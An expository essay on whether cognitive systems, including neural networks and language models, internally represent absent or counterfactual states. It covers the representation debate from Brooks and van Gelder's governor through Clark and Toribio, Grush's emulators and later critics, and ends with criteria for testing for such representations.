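# Whether neural networks represent absent or counterfactual states, and how to test for it

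## Why perception and action may need no internal representation, and absent things may

In cognitive science, an internal representation is a state inside a system that stands for something outside it, which the system can use when the thing itself is out of reach. A driver who remembers that a bridge is closed and turns off two miles before it is using one. For most of the field's history, researchers assumed that all intelligent behaviour works this way. Around 1990, a number of roboticists, modellers and philosophers denied this, citing robots, simulated insects and a steam-engine regulator that did their jobs with apparently nothing inside them standing for anything. In 1994, the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio accepted these examples but argued that the conclusion drawn from them was too broad. A system in constant contact with what it deals with may need no representation,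 but one that has to deal with what is absent, or with what would have happened if things had gone differently, seems to need something inside that stands in for it.

The question has come back with neural networks trained on text, which answer questions about hidden objects, past events and chess moves that nobody played. They may represent the object, event or move internally, or they may be repeating answers from their training data.

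### Networks and language models

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another, and its details come from training rather than from a programmer. Take a network that reads handwritten digits. A picture 28 pixels wide and 28 high becomes a list of 784 brightness values, and the network turns that list into ten scores, one per digit. It does so in stages, or layers. A layer takes the list $x$ that reaches it and computes

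$$h = f(Wx + b),$$

where $W$ is a table of adjustable numbers (the weights), $b$ is a list of adjustable offsets, and $f$ is some simple non-linear function, for instance one that replaces every negative number with zero. The numbers in $h$ are the layer's activations, and they become the input to the next layer. Training begins with random weights. An algorithm compares the network's scores with the right answer, shifts each weight a little in the direction that shrinks the error, and repeats this over many examples. At no point does anybody decide what the activations in the middle layers should stand for, or whether they should stand for anything.

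A language model is a network whose input is text and whose output is a guess at how the text goes on. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Each token becomes a list of numbers. Dozens of layers then rework these lists, and at each layer the list at one position can draw on the lists at earlier positions, so that the activations at the word "it" can come to depend on a noun twenty words back. The final layer yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary. During the main phase of training the algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce

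$$-\log p(t_{n+1} \mid t_1, \ldots, t_n),$$

a quantity that is small when the model gave a high probability to the token that really came next. To produce a sentence, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Developers later train the model further, to follow instructions or solve problems, but each step still goes from the text so far to the next token.

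A model's weights ordinarily stay fixed while it is in use, and they store everything it learned from its training data. Its activations are computed anew for every input. Anything the model works out about the current case must therefore appear in the activations, or in text that it has already produced and now receives as input.

### Control without stand-ins

The argument began with much simpler machines. *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) describes the robots Brooks wanted to replace: Shakey at the research institute SRI, the CART at Stanford, and Hilare in Toulouse. Each sensed its surroundings, built a two- or three-dimensional model of them, and passed the model to a planner, which could then work out a path using only the model. These robots were very slow. Most of the computing went into perception and model-building, and the surroundings had to stay nearly still. The CART's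 estimate of its own position failed when shadows moved with the sun.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, left the model out. His robots had many small controllers, each of which took a few sensor readings and produced one kind of behaviour, and fixed wiring let some signals override others. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, a sympathetic critique from the same journal volume as Brooks's best-known paper, gives the example of a robot that collects drink cans. Its hand controller takes over as soon as the flow of the visual image halts and a streak of red appears. No part of the robot needs a description of the can, a map of the table or a list of goals. If an object looms ahead, a different controller stops the robot, because the wiring gives that signal priority. From outside, the robot seems to choose among aims; inside, the world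 does the choosing. (Herbert, the can collector that came out of Brooks's laboratory, was unreliable, and there is no record of its ever completing the whole task without a fault.)

Kirsh calls behaviour of this sort situation-determined and uses a jigsaw puzzle to show what makes it possible. Several pieces may be playable at any moment, but the current layout determines whether a given piece fits and where. A correct piece never blocks a later correct piece, so the player has no reason to look ahead and needs only to know which corner or notch to look for. This search is visually demanding but takes little reasoning.

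The extent of Brooks's denial is less clear than the slogans of the time suggest. He wrote that complete internal models of the surroundings are impossible to obtain and unnecessary for competent action, which does not rule out incomplete ones. Anna Jordanous's 2020 historical study *Intelligence without Representation*, which borrows the title of his paper, quotes a later passage in which he protests that critics had misread him: "There can, however, be representations which are partial models of the world." He rejected the representation schemes of traditional artificial intelligence and explicit representations of goals. Kirsh, on the other side of the debate, pointed out that Brooks's robots are full of wires whose signals vary with edges and other features of the environment, so Brooks would be a representationalist too if varying together were enough for representation.

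Randall Beer and John Gallagher (1992), in *Evolving Dynamical Neural Networks for Adaptive Behavior*, supplied a case with no human designer to smuggle representations in. They simulated an insect-like body and gave each leg a network of five neurons. Three of the neurons drove the leg: one raised and lowered the foot, and two swung the leg forwards and backwards. The state $y_i$ of each neuron changed continuously according to

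$$\tau_i \frac{dy_i}{dt} = -y_i + \sum_j w_{ji}\,\sigma(y_j + b_j) + I_i,$$

where $\tau_i$ sets how fast the neuron responds, the $w_{ji}$ are the strengths of the connections, $b_j$ is an offset, $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function, and $I_i$ is the weighted signal from a sensor that measures the angle of the leg. A genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the better candidates over many generations, found the numbers. Its score for a candidate was how far the body walked.

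Networks that evolved with the sensor always on came to depend on it, and their rhythm broke down without it. Networks that evolved with the sensor on in some trials and off in others used the leg's angle to walk well when they had it, and kept walking, less well, when the experimenters cut it off. Beer (1995), in *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction*, generalised from work of this kind. A dynamical system is anything whose state changes over time by a rule that equations can express. Beer treats an agent and its environment as two such systems, coupled so that what the agent does generally depends on the interaction between them. This explanation doesn't need to identify a neuron that means "the leg is back". The networks that walk with the sensor off fit this view slightly awkwardly, because an inner process continues without its usual input from outside, though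 a continuing rhythm is not enough to count as a state that stands for where the leg is.

The philosopher Tim van Gelder took his example from the industrial revolution. James Watt's problem was to keep a steam engine's flywheel turning at a constant speed while the load and the boiler pressure varied. Wheeler (1993), in *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers*, goes through van Gelder's argument as it stood in a 1992 manuscript. It begins with an imaginary computational governor, which would run a loop:

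1. Measure the speed of the flywheel.
2. Compare it with the desired speed.
3. If the two differ, measure the steam pressure, calculate the change in pressure required and the valve adjustment that would bring it about, and turn the valve.
4. Go back to the beginning.

Representations are easy to find here, because a number that stands for the speed passes from the meter to the part that computes the discrepancy, which passes on another number. Watt's device has no such numbers. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle, and two hinged arms with metal balls at their ends swing outwards as the spindle speeds up. A linkage from the arms closes the steam valve as they rise, which slows the engine, and opens it as they fall.

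Van Gelder listed five differences between the two governors. The computational governor uses representations, has specialised units that pass messages, and repeats a cycle of measuring, computing and acting. It also has its own timing, whereas the centrifugal governor shares the engine's timing. Finally, an algorithm describes the computational governor best, while the centrifugal governor calls for differential equations. Wheeler points out that these differences are not independent arguments. On van Gelder's definitions, a governor without representations also has no message-passing units or computing cycle. The choice of mathematics depends on whether the governor is computational, so it cannot help settle that question. Apart from the difference in timing, the argument depends almost entirely on whether the angle of the arms represents the speed of the engine.

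It looks as if it should, since faster engines go with higher arms. Van Gelder gave two reasons against. The angle is an effect of the speed and at the same time a cause of it, through the valve, so the relation is not the one-way dependence of a sign on what it signifies. And the neat correspondence holds only in equilibrium. The equation he used for the arms makes this precise:

$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} = (n\omega)^2 \cos\theta \sin\theta - \frac{g}{l}\sin\theta - r\frac{d\theta}{dt}.$$

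Here $\theta$ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, $\omega$ the engine speed, $n$ a gearing constant, $g$ gravity, $l$ the length of the arms and $r$ the friction at the hinges. When the arms have risen and come to rest, both derivatives are zero and the equation reduces to $\cos\theta = g/(l n^2 \omega^2)$, which gives one angle for each speed. If the load then drops suddenly, the engine speeds up before the arms catch up, and until they do, the angle doesn't match the current speed. This is when the governor is most needed. Van Gelder describes the engine and governor as coupled: the speed of the engine sets how the arms move, the arms set the valve, and the valve sets how the speed changes, all continuously and simultaneously.

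Wheeler defends this against several replies. One is that the computational governor is needlessly elaborate, but a simpler one would still have to measure and compute to count as computational. Another is that Watt's governor amounts to a look-up table from speeds to valve settings, but a look-up table measures first and acts afterwards, and Watt's governor has no such stages. A third is that Watt's governor is an analog computer because it turns speeds into valve angles according to a mathematical function. Van Gelder can accept this, since he denies only that the governor manipulates representations.

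The two reasons are weaker than the defence. When a driver glances at the speedometer and eases off the pedal, the needle is both an effect and a cause of the car's speed, but it still indicates that speed. A slow thermometer is still a thermometer, even though it lags behind the temperature. William Bechtel (1998), in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, argued that the arm angle does represent engine speed, because the valve linkage uses it as an indication of that speed. Whoever is right, the governor never has to work without the engine present, because the flywheel is turning the spindle whenever the governor acts.

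### Representation-hungry problems

Clark and Toribio (1994), in *Doing without Representing?*, built their reply on that last fact. Leg angle, engine speed and the red streak in front of the camera are all there when the system needs them, and a well-tuned system can let them steer it. No governor has to decide today what to do about a load that will come off the engine tomorrow. So the success of these devices is evidence about problems of their own kind, and Clark and Toribio held that it does not generalise to problems of other kinds. They called a problem "representation-hungry" if it meets one or both of these conditions:

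- it involves reasoning about absent, non-existent or counterfactual states of affairs;
- it requires the system to respond selectively to properties whose physical manifestations are complex and unruly.

Past and future events are absent, as distant places are, and so are the outcomes of actions that an agent is only considering. Clark and Toribio's animal example is grooming among rhesus macaques. Suppose that how one monkey treats another depends on who groomed whom some days ago. The grooming is over and no longer produces any signal that could guide behaviour. Yet the monkey's behaviour still fits it, so something present must distinguish companions that did the grooming from those that did not. If nothing in the surroundings does, something in the monkey must, and that inner state guides its behaviour in place of the grooming.

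The step about the surroundings matters because an event can be long past and still have a present sign. A state is absent in the relevant sense if no signal from it, direct or left behind, reaches the system when it has to act. If grooming left a scent on the fur, for example, a monkey could respond to the scent, and the past event would pose no more of a problem than a can on a table. Kirsh makes this point about animals retracing their steps. Many can tell by smell whether they have been at a spot before, while a human, who relies on sight, must recognise the place from a new angle and so needs a record that does not depend on the original viewpoint.

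The condition about unruly properties can apply to things in full view. A ring, a fountain pen and a summer palace can all have the property of belonging to the Pope, yet they share no colour, shape, smell or texture that a detector could pick up. Two pens from the same factory can look alike although only one of them is his. Kirsh imagines a door-finding robot in a building where a top right corner and a bottom left corner in suitable opposition occur on all doors and on nothing else. That robot can find doors with just a corner detector. Nobody can build a similar detector for the Pope's property, because the list of things that might belong to him is open-ended and they have no physical feature in common.

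Clark and Toribio described what a system must do in such a case as compressing and dilating its input space. Each possible sensory input is a point in this space, and similar inputs are close together. The system must bring together the ring and the palace, which are far apart (compression), and separate the two pens, which are almost on top of each other (dilation), using whatever other information it has about them. A small network can illustrate compression. It receives two binary inputs and must output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The inputs (0,1) and (1,0) need the same answer although they differ in both places, while (0,0), which is closer to each of them, needs the other answer. A single layer that adds up weighted inputs and applies a threshold cannot do this. A middle layer with two units solves the problem if one unit switches on when at least one input is 1 and the other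 only when both are. This layer groups inputs by the answer they need rather than by their similarity, because (0,1) and (1,0) now produce identical activations, with the first unit on and the second off. The output unit can then separate this pattern from the others with a single threshold.

If such modest regrouping counts as representation, then a system needs little to have representations, and Clark and Toribio accepted something close to that. They thought the choice between "representational" and "non-representational" too crude and proposed a continuum of degrees and kinds. Nearly any trained network with middle layers compresses and dilates its inputs, so a test that detects this does not show whether the network also has a state that stands for something absent.

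### How much the argument establishes

Clark and Toribio concluded that problems of these kinds call for internal representation *prima facie*, meaning that they appear to need it until someone shows otherwise. They did not prove that a system without stand-ins must fail. Their claim that the case studies do not generalise is better supported, because it follows from how the devices work. The governor succeeds because the engine is always turning its spindle, so it is no guide to how a device could work with no engine present. Their claim that absent states need inner stand-ins rests on the difficulty of seeing how else a system could do the job, and building the right machine sometimes removes that kind of difficulty. Some later authors tried to define stand-ins more exactly, in some cases using emulators (inner models that predict what a body or environment would do and can run without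 input from it). Others denied that absence requires a stand-in.

Kirsh had drawn a similar boundary three years earlier by asking when situation-determined control fails. He was challenging Brooks's suggestion that about 97 per cent of human activity uses mechanisms that people share with insects. Kirsh argued that such control works only while the surroundings offer enough perceptible cues to determine a next action that will have no irreversibly bad consequences. It fails when a task needs knowledge that the agent must get from memory or by reasoning. He named five kinds of activity that it cannot handle: dealing with other agents, whose behaviour one has to predict; responding to things beyond the range of the senses, such as future dangers; using a recipe or a piece of advice, which comes from no particular point of view; solving problems, such as how many sheets of paper will wrap a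 parcel; and creative activity, including much of language. Even making tea for guests requires more than perception. Cues may be enough for pouring and stirring, but loading the tray depends on how many items are still to come, how well they will stack and what the walk to the parlour will be like.

Kirsh is most careful in his treatment of the future, where he concedes that simple machinery may sometimes be enough. The controllers in Brooks's robots were finite-state machines, devices with a limited number of internal states and fixed rules for moving between them. Those states can carry information about what comes next. Kirsh allows that a set of linked machines might cope if the future is a simple function of what the robot perceives now. The difficulty arises when the same present could lead to several futures, some favouring one action and some another, because the agent then has to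 weigh them against each other. He describes driving home on autopilot until he comes to a junction where he must pick the boulevard or the highway. Nothing he can see there settles the choice, which depends on how he thinks of the two journeys, at most one of which will take place.

Other people add to the branching possibilities an agent has to consider. In a competitive setting, the effect of an action often depends on how others interpret it, so the agent has to consider how they would interpret each action it could take. These interpretations are counterfactual states in the strict sense, and Kirsh says it is hard to see how a system could consider them without conceptual representations. Like Clark and Toribio's argument, his relies on the difficulty of seeing how a system could do without representations, which doesn't show that no system could.

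Kirsh's argument is also about concepts, which demand more than stand-ins do. He speaks of concept-free control and avoids "representation-free" because he thinks the deep issue is whether an agent has concepts. An agent with a concept can pick out a property that several things share, entertain the thought that some further thing has it, and recombine the parts of that thought with others. For example, an agent with the concept *red* can consider that an apple might be red whether or not it is. A stand-in in Clark and Toribio's sense need not be so versatile. The macaque's inner trace of who groomed whom could guide its behaviour toward that one companion and be useless for anything else. A system might therefore pass a test for stand-ins and fail a test for concepts, so a tester has to say beforehand which one is being tested.

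None of these arguments depends on whether the system is a neural network. In the early 1990s many people saw networks, which connectionists proposed as models of the mind, as the main alternative to the rule-following symbol systems of classical artificial intelligence. But Clark and Toribio open by noting that connectionism and classicism both put internal representation at the centre of the study of mind. Wheeler, who wanted to overturn that consensus, also counts the overwhelming majority of connectionists among its supporters. Connectionist representations are patterns spread over many units rather than a single symbol for each thing, but their defenders took them to be representations. Kirsh also allows that an architecture could in principle have everything he means by concepts without passing anything like symbols around.

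Yet Beer and Gallagher's leg controllers, which supported the opposite side, are also neural networks, so being a neural network doesn't determine whether a system needs internal representations. The same five neurons under the same equation could be part of a device that receives the leg's angle at every instant or one that has to act on an angle it last received a minute ago. The argument for an internal stand-in applies only to the second device. A language model can face both kinds of problem on a single page of text. When it has to copy a name from the previous sentence, the name is in the input, but when it has to give the square where a knight would now stand if its last move had gone the other way, the input may not contain that square.

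## What off-line representation is, and whether absence requires it

A device that has to act on a leg angle it last received a minute ago must carry something across that minute. Clark and Toribio called whatever it carries a stand-in, but they said little about what separates a stand-in from any other leftover of an earlier event. For a definition they went to the philosopher John Haugeland, who in 1991 had set three conditions for calling a system representational. Facchin (2026), in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, restates them roughly as follows:

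1. The system coordinates its behaviour with something that is not reliably present.
2. It does this by having something else stand in for that thing.
3. The stand-in is part of a general representational scheme.

A navigator in fog meets all three conditions. She avoids a reef she cannot see by looking at a pencil mark on a chart, and the mark works because every point on the chart corresponds to a place at sea under one scale and orientation. A knot in a handkerchief that reminds its owner of an errand fails the third condition, because tying it differently would not have meant a different errand.

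The first condition does not require permanent absence, since a navigator who uses a chart in fog may keep using it after the fog lifts. Facchin objects that the third condition is circular because it explains representation in terms of a "representational scheme". It is circular as worded, but not if "scheme" just means a single rule that pairs many possible states of the stand-in with many possible states of what it stands in for. A tester can look for such a rule without first deciding what counts as a representation.

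### An inner model that runs without its target

In 1999, Clark returned to the subject with the philosopher Rick Grush in the paper *Towards a Cognitive Robotics*. They wanted the simplest case that would still deserve the word "representation", and they found it in fast arm movements. According to *Computational Thinkers*, a set of lecture slides based on their work, the brain needs at least 200 to 500 milliseconds to use signals from the joints and muscles, yet people make what look like feedback-guided corrections within the first 70 milliseconds of a reach. The arm is present throughout, but its signals arrive too late to guide these corrections. Clark and Grush proposed that a circuit in the brain predicts the signals, and that the same circuit may go on predicting when the arm doesn't move at all. Their minimal case of real internal representation was an inner model that a system can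 use while its target is absent.

An emulator, as Grush (2004), in *The emulation theory of representation*, uses the word, is a device that gives nearly the same outputs as some other system when it gets the same inputs. During a reach it works in a cycle:

1. The motor centres send a command to the muscles, and a copy of the command goes to the emulator.
2. From its previous estimate of the arm's state and the copied command, the emulator computes what state the arm should now be in and what the senses should report.
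3. When the real report arrives, the emulator compares it with the predicted one.
4. It moves its estimate part of the way towards the report. How far depends on whether the prediction or the senses are more reliable.

For the arithmetic, Grush borrows the Kalman filter, a method engineers use to track a changing system from imperfect measurements. His illustration is ship navigation, which has only one dimension if the ship sails along a straight channel. Let $\hat r_{t-1}$ be the crew's estimate of the ship's position an hour ago and $e_t$ the distance the engine should have driven it since. The prediction is

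$$\hat r_t^- = \hat r_{t-1} + e_t.$$

The crew then takes bearings on landmarks, which put the ship at $s_t$, and corrects the prediction:

$$\hat r_t = \hat r_t^- + K\,(s_t - \hat r_t^-).$$

The correction weight $K$, which engineers call the Kalman gain, lies between 0 and 1. In this one-dimensional case $K = P/(P+R)$, where $P$ is the expected squared error of the prediction and $R$ is that of the bearings. When the bearings are poor, $R$ is large and $K$ is small, so the crew relies mostly on its prediction. Strong, unpredictable currents make $P$ large and push $K$ towards 1, the value at which the estimate equals the latest reading.

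Suppose last hour's estimate had an expected squared error of 1 km², currents add another 1 km² every hour, and the bearings have an expected squared error of 2 km². Then $P = 2$ and $K = 2/(2+2) = 0.5$. The correction brings the estimate's expected squared error back down to 1 km², so $K$ stays at 0.5 each hour. The engine drives the ship 10 km an hour, and on this trip a current unknown to the crew carries it 1 km further each hour.

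| Hour | True position (km) | Bearings (km) | Prediction (km) | Estimate, $K = 0.5$ (km) | Estimate, $K = 0$ (km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 12 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| 2 | 22 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 20 |
| 3 | 33 | 34 | 31 | 32.5 | 30 |

In the first hour the crew predicts 10, reads 12 and estimates $10 + 0.5 \times 2 = 11$. In the third hour it predicts 31, reads 34 and estimates $31 + 0.5 \times 3 = 32.5$. With correction, the estimate stays within a kilometre of the ship. With $K = 0$ the bearings have no effect, so the estimate depends only on the starting point, the rule and the engine commands, and the error grows from 1 km to 2 to 3.

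For imagery, Grush requires both setting $K$ to zero and stopping the commands from taking effect. A crew that ignores its bearings while the engine runs is still estimating where the ship really is. But a crew in harbour can put 15 km an hour into the same equation and get positions of 15, 30 and 45 km for a voyage it has not begun. The position at 45 km is a counterfactual state, which the crew calculates by the procedure it uses at sea. Grush's theory is that people imagine movements in the same way. The motor centres drive the emulator, but no command reaches the muscles and no sensory input corrects the emulator, whose mock sensations are the imagery. Grush (2002), in *An introduction to the main principles of emulation*, adds that a system can use this to choose between plans, by running each one and comparing the outcomes.

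Grush's clearest evidence concerns the ordinary, on-line use of the emulator. Daniel Wolpert, Zoubin Ghahramani and Michael Jordan had people move a hand without seeing it and then say where it was. People overestimated how far the hand had gone, and the overestimate grew for movements of up to about a second and then shrank. A Kalman filter would behave like this, because errors in its predictions add up until feedback arrives and corrects the estimate. Wolpert and his colleagues argued that neither the senses alone nor the motor commands alone could produce the pattern. Grush's evidence for off-line use is more anecdotal. Amputees whose arm was paralysed for some time before its removal usually cannot move their phantom arm at will, while those who lost the arm without a period of paralysis first usually can. On his account, the emulator of a paralysed arm has learned that no command changes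 anything. He got the observation from a personal communication, and he says it has exceptions.

Correct predictions don't show how an emulator makes them, which complicates the search for one. Grush allows that an emulator might be a large look-up table of past input and output sequences, which returns the closest match. He assumes instead what he calls an articulated model, in which one part of the circuit corresponds to the elbow's angle, another to the arm's inertia, and the parts affect each other as the real quantities do. Only in the articulated model could anyone point to a state that stands for the elbow's angle.

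The other complication is a predictor that cannot run off-line. *Computational Thinkers* considers a forward model (another name for an emulator) that runs only during a movement, always just ahead of it. Such a model predicts signals that have not yet arrived, but it is harder to say whether its states stand in for the arm or merely carry information about it. The slides allow that they may stand in for the arm, but draw the important line between models that can be used off-line and those that cannot. Testers can sensibly draw the same line, because a system that can run its model off-line gives them something to observe.

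### The removed sideboard

In *Representation-hunger reconsidered* (2014), Degenaar and Myin deny that absence strengthens the case for representation. They claim that if perceiving and acting don't require inner representations, then dealing with absent things needn't either. They take no position on whether perceiving and acting do require them.

They imagine a woman who has to walk around a sideboard to get to the other end of her hallway. One day somebody takes the sideboard away, but the lights are off or her mind is elsewhere, and she walks the same curve as always. If her habit involved no representation before, it would be strange if removing the sideboard added one. The processes inside her may be the same as before. If it was right to describe them then as "responding to the sideboard", its absence alone is no reason to describe them now as "standing in for it".

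This works as an argument that absence alone does not make behaviour representational. But with the sideboard gone, her curve is a mistake, and Haugeland's first condition requires behaviour that fits the missing thing. The night before the removal is a better test. The sideboard is still in the dark hall and sends her no signal, yet she avoids it, while a visitor would walk into it. Something in her must explain the difference. It could be a routine for walking one curve or something more like a stand-in for the sideboard, and changing the task would help to tell which. She might have to come in from the opposite door, carry a ladder through, or say whether a pram would fit. A routine for one curve would not help her do these things. If she manages them in the dark, "responding to" the sideboard is a poor description, because no signal from it reaches her and she has never made these responses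 before.

Degenaar and Myin are also right that removing a thing doesn't change the nature of the state inside. The argument from absence doesn't need such a change, because removal can show what the state could already do. When a steam engine's flywheel stops, the arms of its governor drop, and nothing in the device tracks the speed any more. On the ship, though, the crew's estimate keeps changing with each command after the bearings stop, and stays roughly right for a while. The estimate could already do this at $K = 0.5$, but while bearings were still coming in, an observer could not easily have told how much of its accuracy depended on them.

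Degenaar and Myin expected readers to find the sideboard example contrived, so they move on to visual imagery, where the object is normally absent. They draw on theories that treat imagining as perceiving again without the object. In the version they find most useful, perception is a pattern of exploration. When the eyes move over a red patch, for example, the input changes in ways specific to red patches. Imagery would then partly repeat that exploration, mostly covertly. They cite work showing that people who imagine an object make some of the same eye movements as people who look at it, and that making random eye movements disrupts imagery. Many brain areas are active in both perception and imagery. They argue that if perception is an interaction with the environment that no inner picture mediates, imagery might not need one either.

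The problem is what replaces the patch. While someone looks at the patch, it determines how the input changes as the eyes move. Once it is gone, the eyes can repeat their movements, but nothing outside supplies the changes. Grush had made this point against the theory that imagining a movement is simply running the motor centres without the muscles. Motor commands are different from the sensations that follow from them, and only the body, or something that emulates it, can turn the commands into sensations. He compares the theory to a pilot who moves her hands and feet without an aircraft or a flight simulator and still expects instrument readings.

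For vision, *Computational Thinkers* describes a simulated robot by Mel that has the missing component. As the robot moves around wire-frame shapes, a network learns to predict the next image from the current image and the motor command. Later the robot shuts off its camera and legs, feeds each predicted image back into the network, and produces the views it would have seen if it had walked around the object.

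Degenaar and Myin could accept all this machinery and still deny that its states represent anything. Their position would then depend much more on what counts as representation than on absence. Bach, Frank and Kunde (2022) also criticize the re-enactment theory, but they do not share Grush's view. In *Why motor imagery is not really motoric*, they dispute the common assumption that imagining an action recruits the motor processes that carry it out. If they are right, Grush is wrong about what drives the emulator, although something would still have to supply the imagined effects.

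### Representing a thing and containing a representation of it

Another objection, from the philosopher Farid Zahnoun, is that the argument confuses what needs explaining with what does the explaining. When a woman thinks about a cathedral she has never seen, she represents the cathedral in the everyday sense that her thought is about it. This is the fact to explain, and one hypothesis is that she does it by having something in her head that represents the cathedral. Zahnoun suggests that inferring the hypothesis directly from the fact relies on the old principle that like causes like, as if only something representational inside could produce something representational outside.

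Degenaar and Myin describe the same slip as two stipulations: first that any capacity for dealing with absent things is representational, and then that any inner state involved in that capacity must be representational too. Once both are stipulated, no finding about the brain could count for or against inner representations. *Computational Thinkers* concedes that people could, as a matter of logic, represent absent things without using any inner stand-ins that could run on their own.

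Considering Haugeland's conditions separately avoids the confusion. The first concerns behaviour, so an experimenter can establish it without examining the system's internals. The second concerns those internals and needs its own evidence. Zahnoun's objection therefore succeeds against inferring the second condition from the first alone, but not against treating success with absent things as a reason to look for internal evidence.

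Clark and Toribio seem to have been making an empirical complaint, that their opponents had yet to produce a model that handles absent things. Facchin reads them this way, and argues that Degenaar, Myin and Zahnoun all misread the challenge as the conceptual claim that cognition about absent things must involve representations. He quotes Clark and Toribio's own statement that an explanation free of representations is not "simply inconceivable". The empirical reading fits the text better, and it makes the argument easier to answer, since a single good model of the right kind of task would weaken it.

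### A dynamical model of imagined reaching

Van Rooij, Bongers and Haselager (2000) tried to supply that model in *The Dynamics of Simple Prediction*. Their task, judging the outcome of an action one only imagines, came from a list of representation-hungry problems in a later book by Clark. Fourteen people each stood facing a small cylinder on a table, 75 cm beyond the furthest point they could reach with a bare hand. The experimenter gave them wooden rods between 57 and 91.5 cm long, one at a time, and they said whether they could reach the cylinder with each. They never tried, and nobody told them whether they were right. In some series the rods got longer by 1.5 cm at a time, in others they got shorter, and in others the order was random.

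The model treats the judgement as a ball in a landscape whose height at $x$ is

$$V(x) = kx - \tfrac{1}{2}x^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}x^4.$$

One valley is "yes" and the other is "no", and $k$ tilts the landscape. When $k$ lies between about $-0.385$ and $0.385$ both valleys exist, and the ball tends to stay in the one it is already in. Outside that range only one valley is left. The tilt depends on the rod and on the person's previous answers:

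$$k = \lambda + (N_{no} - N_{yes})\,S,$$

where $\lambda$ increases in proportion to rod length, $N_{no}$ and $N_{yes}$ grow as the person repeats each answer, and $S$ stands for characteristics of the person. A run of "no" answers raises $k$ faster than the rods lengthen, so the switch to "yes" should come early. A run of "yes" answers should hasten the switch back in the same way.

People mostly behaved like this. Two of them said "yes" even to the shortest rods and were excluded from the analysis. The other twelve switched to "yes" at 66.9 cm on average as the rods got longer, and back to "no" at 70.7 cm as they got shorter, although the true boundary was 75 cm. In 66 of the paired series, the switch to "yes" came at a shorter rod than the switch back to "no". In 20, people kept their previous answer for longer and the pattern was reversed. The researchers concluded that shifting valleys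 explain such predictions better than stable representational structures do. Their journal version, *A non-representational approach to imagined action* (2002), has a bolder title, but its abstract claims only that the judgements "can be understood" in these terms.

The model fits the answers well, but the experiment doesn't fully answer Clark and Toribio. Although the reach lies in the future, everything that determines its outcome is present, since the rod is in the person's hand and the table is in view. Kirsh had already conceded that simple machinery may be enough to deal with a future that is a simple function of the present scene. The experimenters could have made the task depend on an absent state by taking the rod away or covering the table before asking.

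The model also explains little about how people make the comparison. It takes $\lambda$ as given and describes how answers drift around a boundary. Someone who imagined every reach in detail, and whose standard for "yes" shifted with repetition, could produce the same curves. The terms $N_{no}$ and $N_{yes}$ also depend on answers given several rods earlier, so the equation requires something in the person to change as these numbers grow. That change is an inner trace of past events, though it may be a very crude one, closer to fatigue than to a stand-in.

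More generally, a good dynamical model doesn't settle the matter because it can predict what a system does without showing what the system represents. The Kalman filter is a dynamical system too, and someone who had never heard of ships could use its equations to predict the crew's estimates. *Computational Thinkers* makes this point in reply to the complaint that an emulator is "just another dynamical system". Its example is a set of small demonstration networks that emulate an arm, in which one unit comes to track the angle of the elbow. Knowing what the unit tracks explains why it connects to its neighbours as it does, and which other circuits could do the same job.

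A task that required planning would be harder for the dynamical approach to explain. Schlosser argues in *Embodied cognition and temporally extended agency* that even if thought about absent and abstract things could be explained without representations, planning over time would still seem to require them. Van Rooij's participants did not need to plan, because they completed each judgement before the next rod arrived.

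### Information left in the surroundings

Facchin himself objects that when a target sends no signal, something else in the surroundings usually supplies the information. He thinks the challenge tacitly assumes that nothing does.

His example is Benedetta, who lands at Malpensa airport on her first visit to Milan and wants to see the cathedral, some 60 km away. No signal from the cathedral reaches her, and she has no map of the city in her head. She takes a train to the central station, changes to the yellow metro line, gets off at the third stop and walks up the stairs into the cathedral square. She can get the information she needs along the way from signs, maps, her phone and passers-by.

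Other examples don't depend on human writing. Some wasps leave a chemical mark where they have searched and later respond to it. Robots with no memory can learn mazes in which an early cue determines a later turn. The cue makes them drive at a particular distance from the wall, and they are still at that distance when they reach the junction. Even Clark and Toribio's macaques may not need a record of who groomed whom, because they could learn a good deal about alliances by looking around. Facchin cites field studies in which animals with close ties forage and sleep near each other, and in which untrained humans can recognize signs of rank.

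The examples are each persuasive, and the macaque example damages the original argument, which assumed that the grooming had left no visible trace. Facchin's argument is weaker as a general defence. He states the premise as a claim about environments in general and shows that this claim is false. But the challenge is to people who say that no cognition involves representations, and a small class of hard cases is enough to make their view premature. Facchin mentions two candidates, dreaming and recalling an event that nothing in the surroundings brings to mind. He sets them aside because they are exceptions and because he isn't trying to prove that representations don't exist, but this leaves them unexplained.

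His second argument is that the challenge has already been met, even if the premise is true. Many defenders of representation hold that signals from the body reach the brain too late to help control it. By their standards, a moving body is an absent target, and Brooks's and Beer's machines control moving bodies without representations. But fast reaching is difficult because of the delay. A robot whose sensor signals arrive well within the time it takes to move a leg doesn't face that difficulty, so its success doesn't show how a system copes with late signals.

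Benedetta's signs and maps are external stand-ins, and *Computational Thinkers* counts both internal and external stand-ins as ways of breaking free from the immediate signal. Her journey therefore satisfies a good part of Haugeland's definition, even though the stand-ins are on the station walls. This would not trouble Facchin, since nobody in this debate denies that public signs exist, but it matters to a tester who wants to know what is inside a system.

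### What a tester has to show

If an experimenter cuts off a system's input and its activity continues, the system has done no more than the evolved leg controllers did when they kept walking without their sensor. A rhythm continues in the same way whatever the outside thing is doing. The ship's estimate in the last column of the table, by contrast, depends on the crew's orders. If they had ordered 15 km an hour, it would have read 45 at the end instead of 30, which would have been about right for a ship under those orders. The experimenter therefore has to vary the absent state, or the actions that would change it, and check that the system's internal state varies to match. The internal state must also affect the system's behaviour, since a state that matches but has no effect fails Haugeland's second condition.

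The other requirement, which comes from Facchin's examples, is to show that the system could not have got the information from its present input. With an animal or a robot, the tester can do this by arranging two histories that end in exactly the same present surroundings but call for different actions. If the system reliably acts correctly after both, something inside it must have differed. The system's own position must also be the same in both cases, because otherwise a robot could pass by sensing its distance from the wall rather than by remembering.

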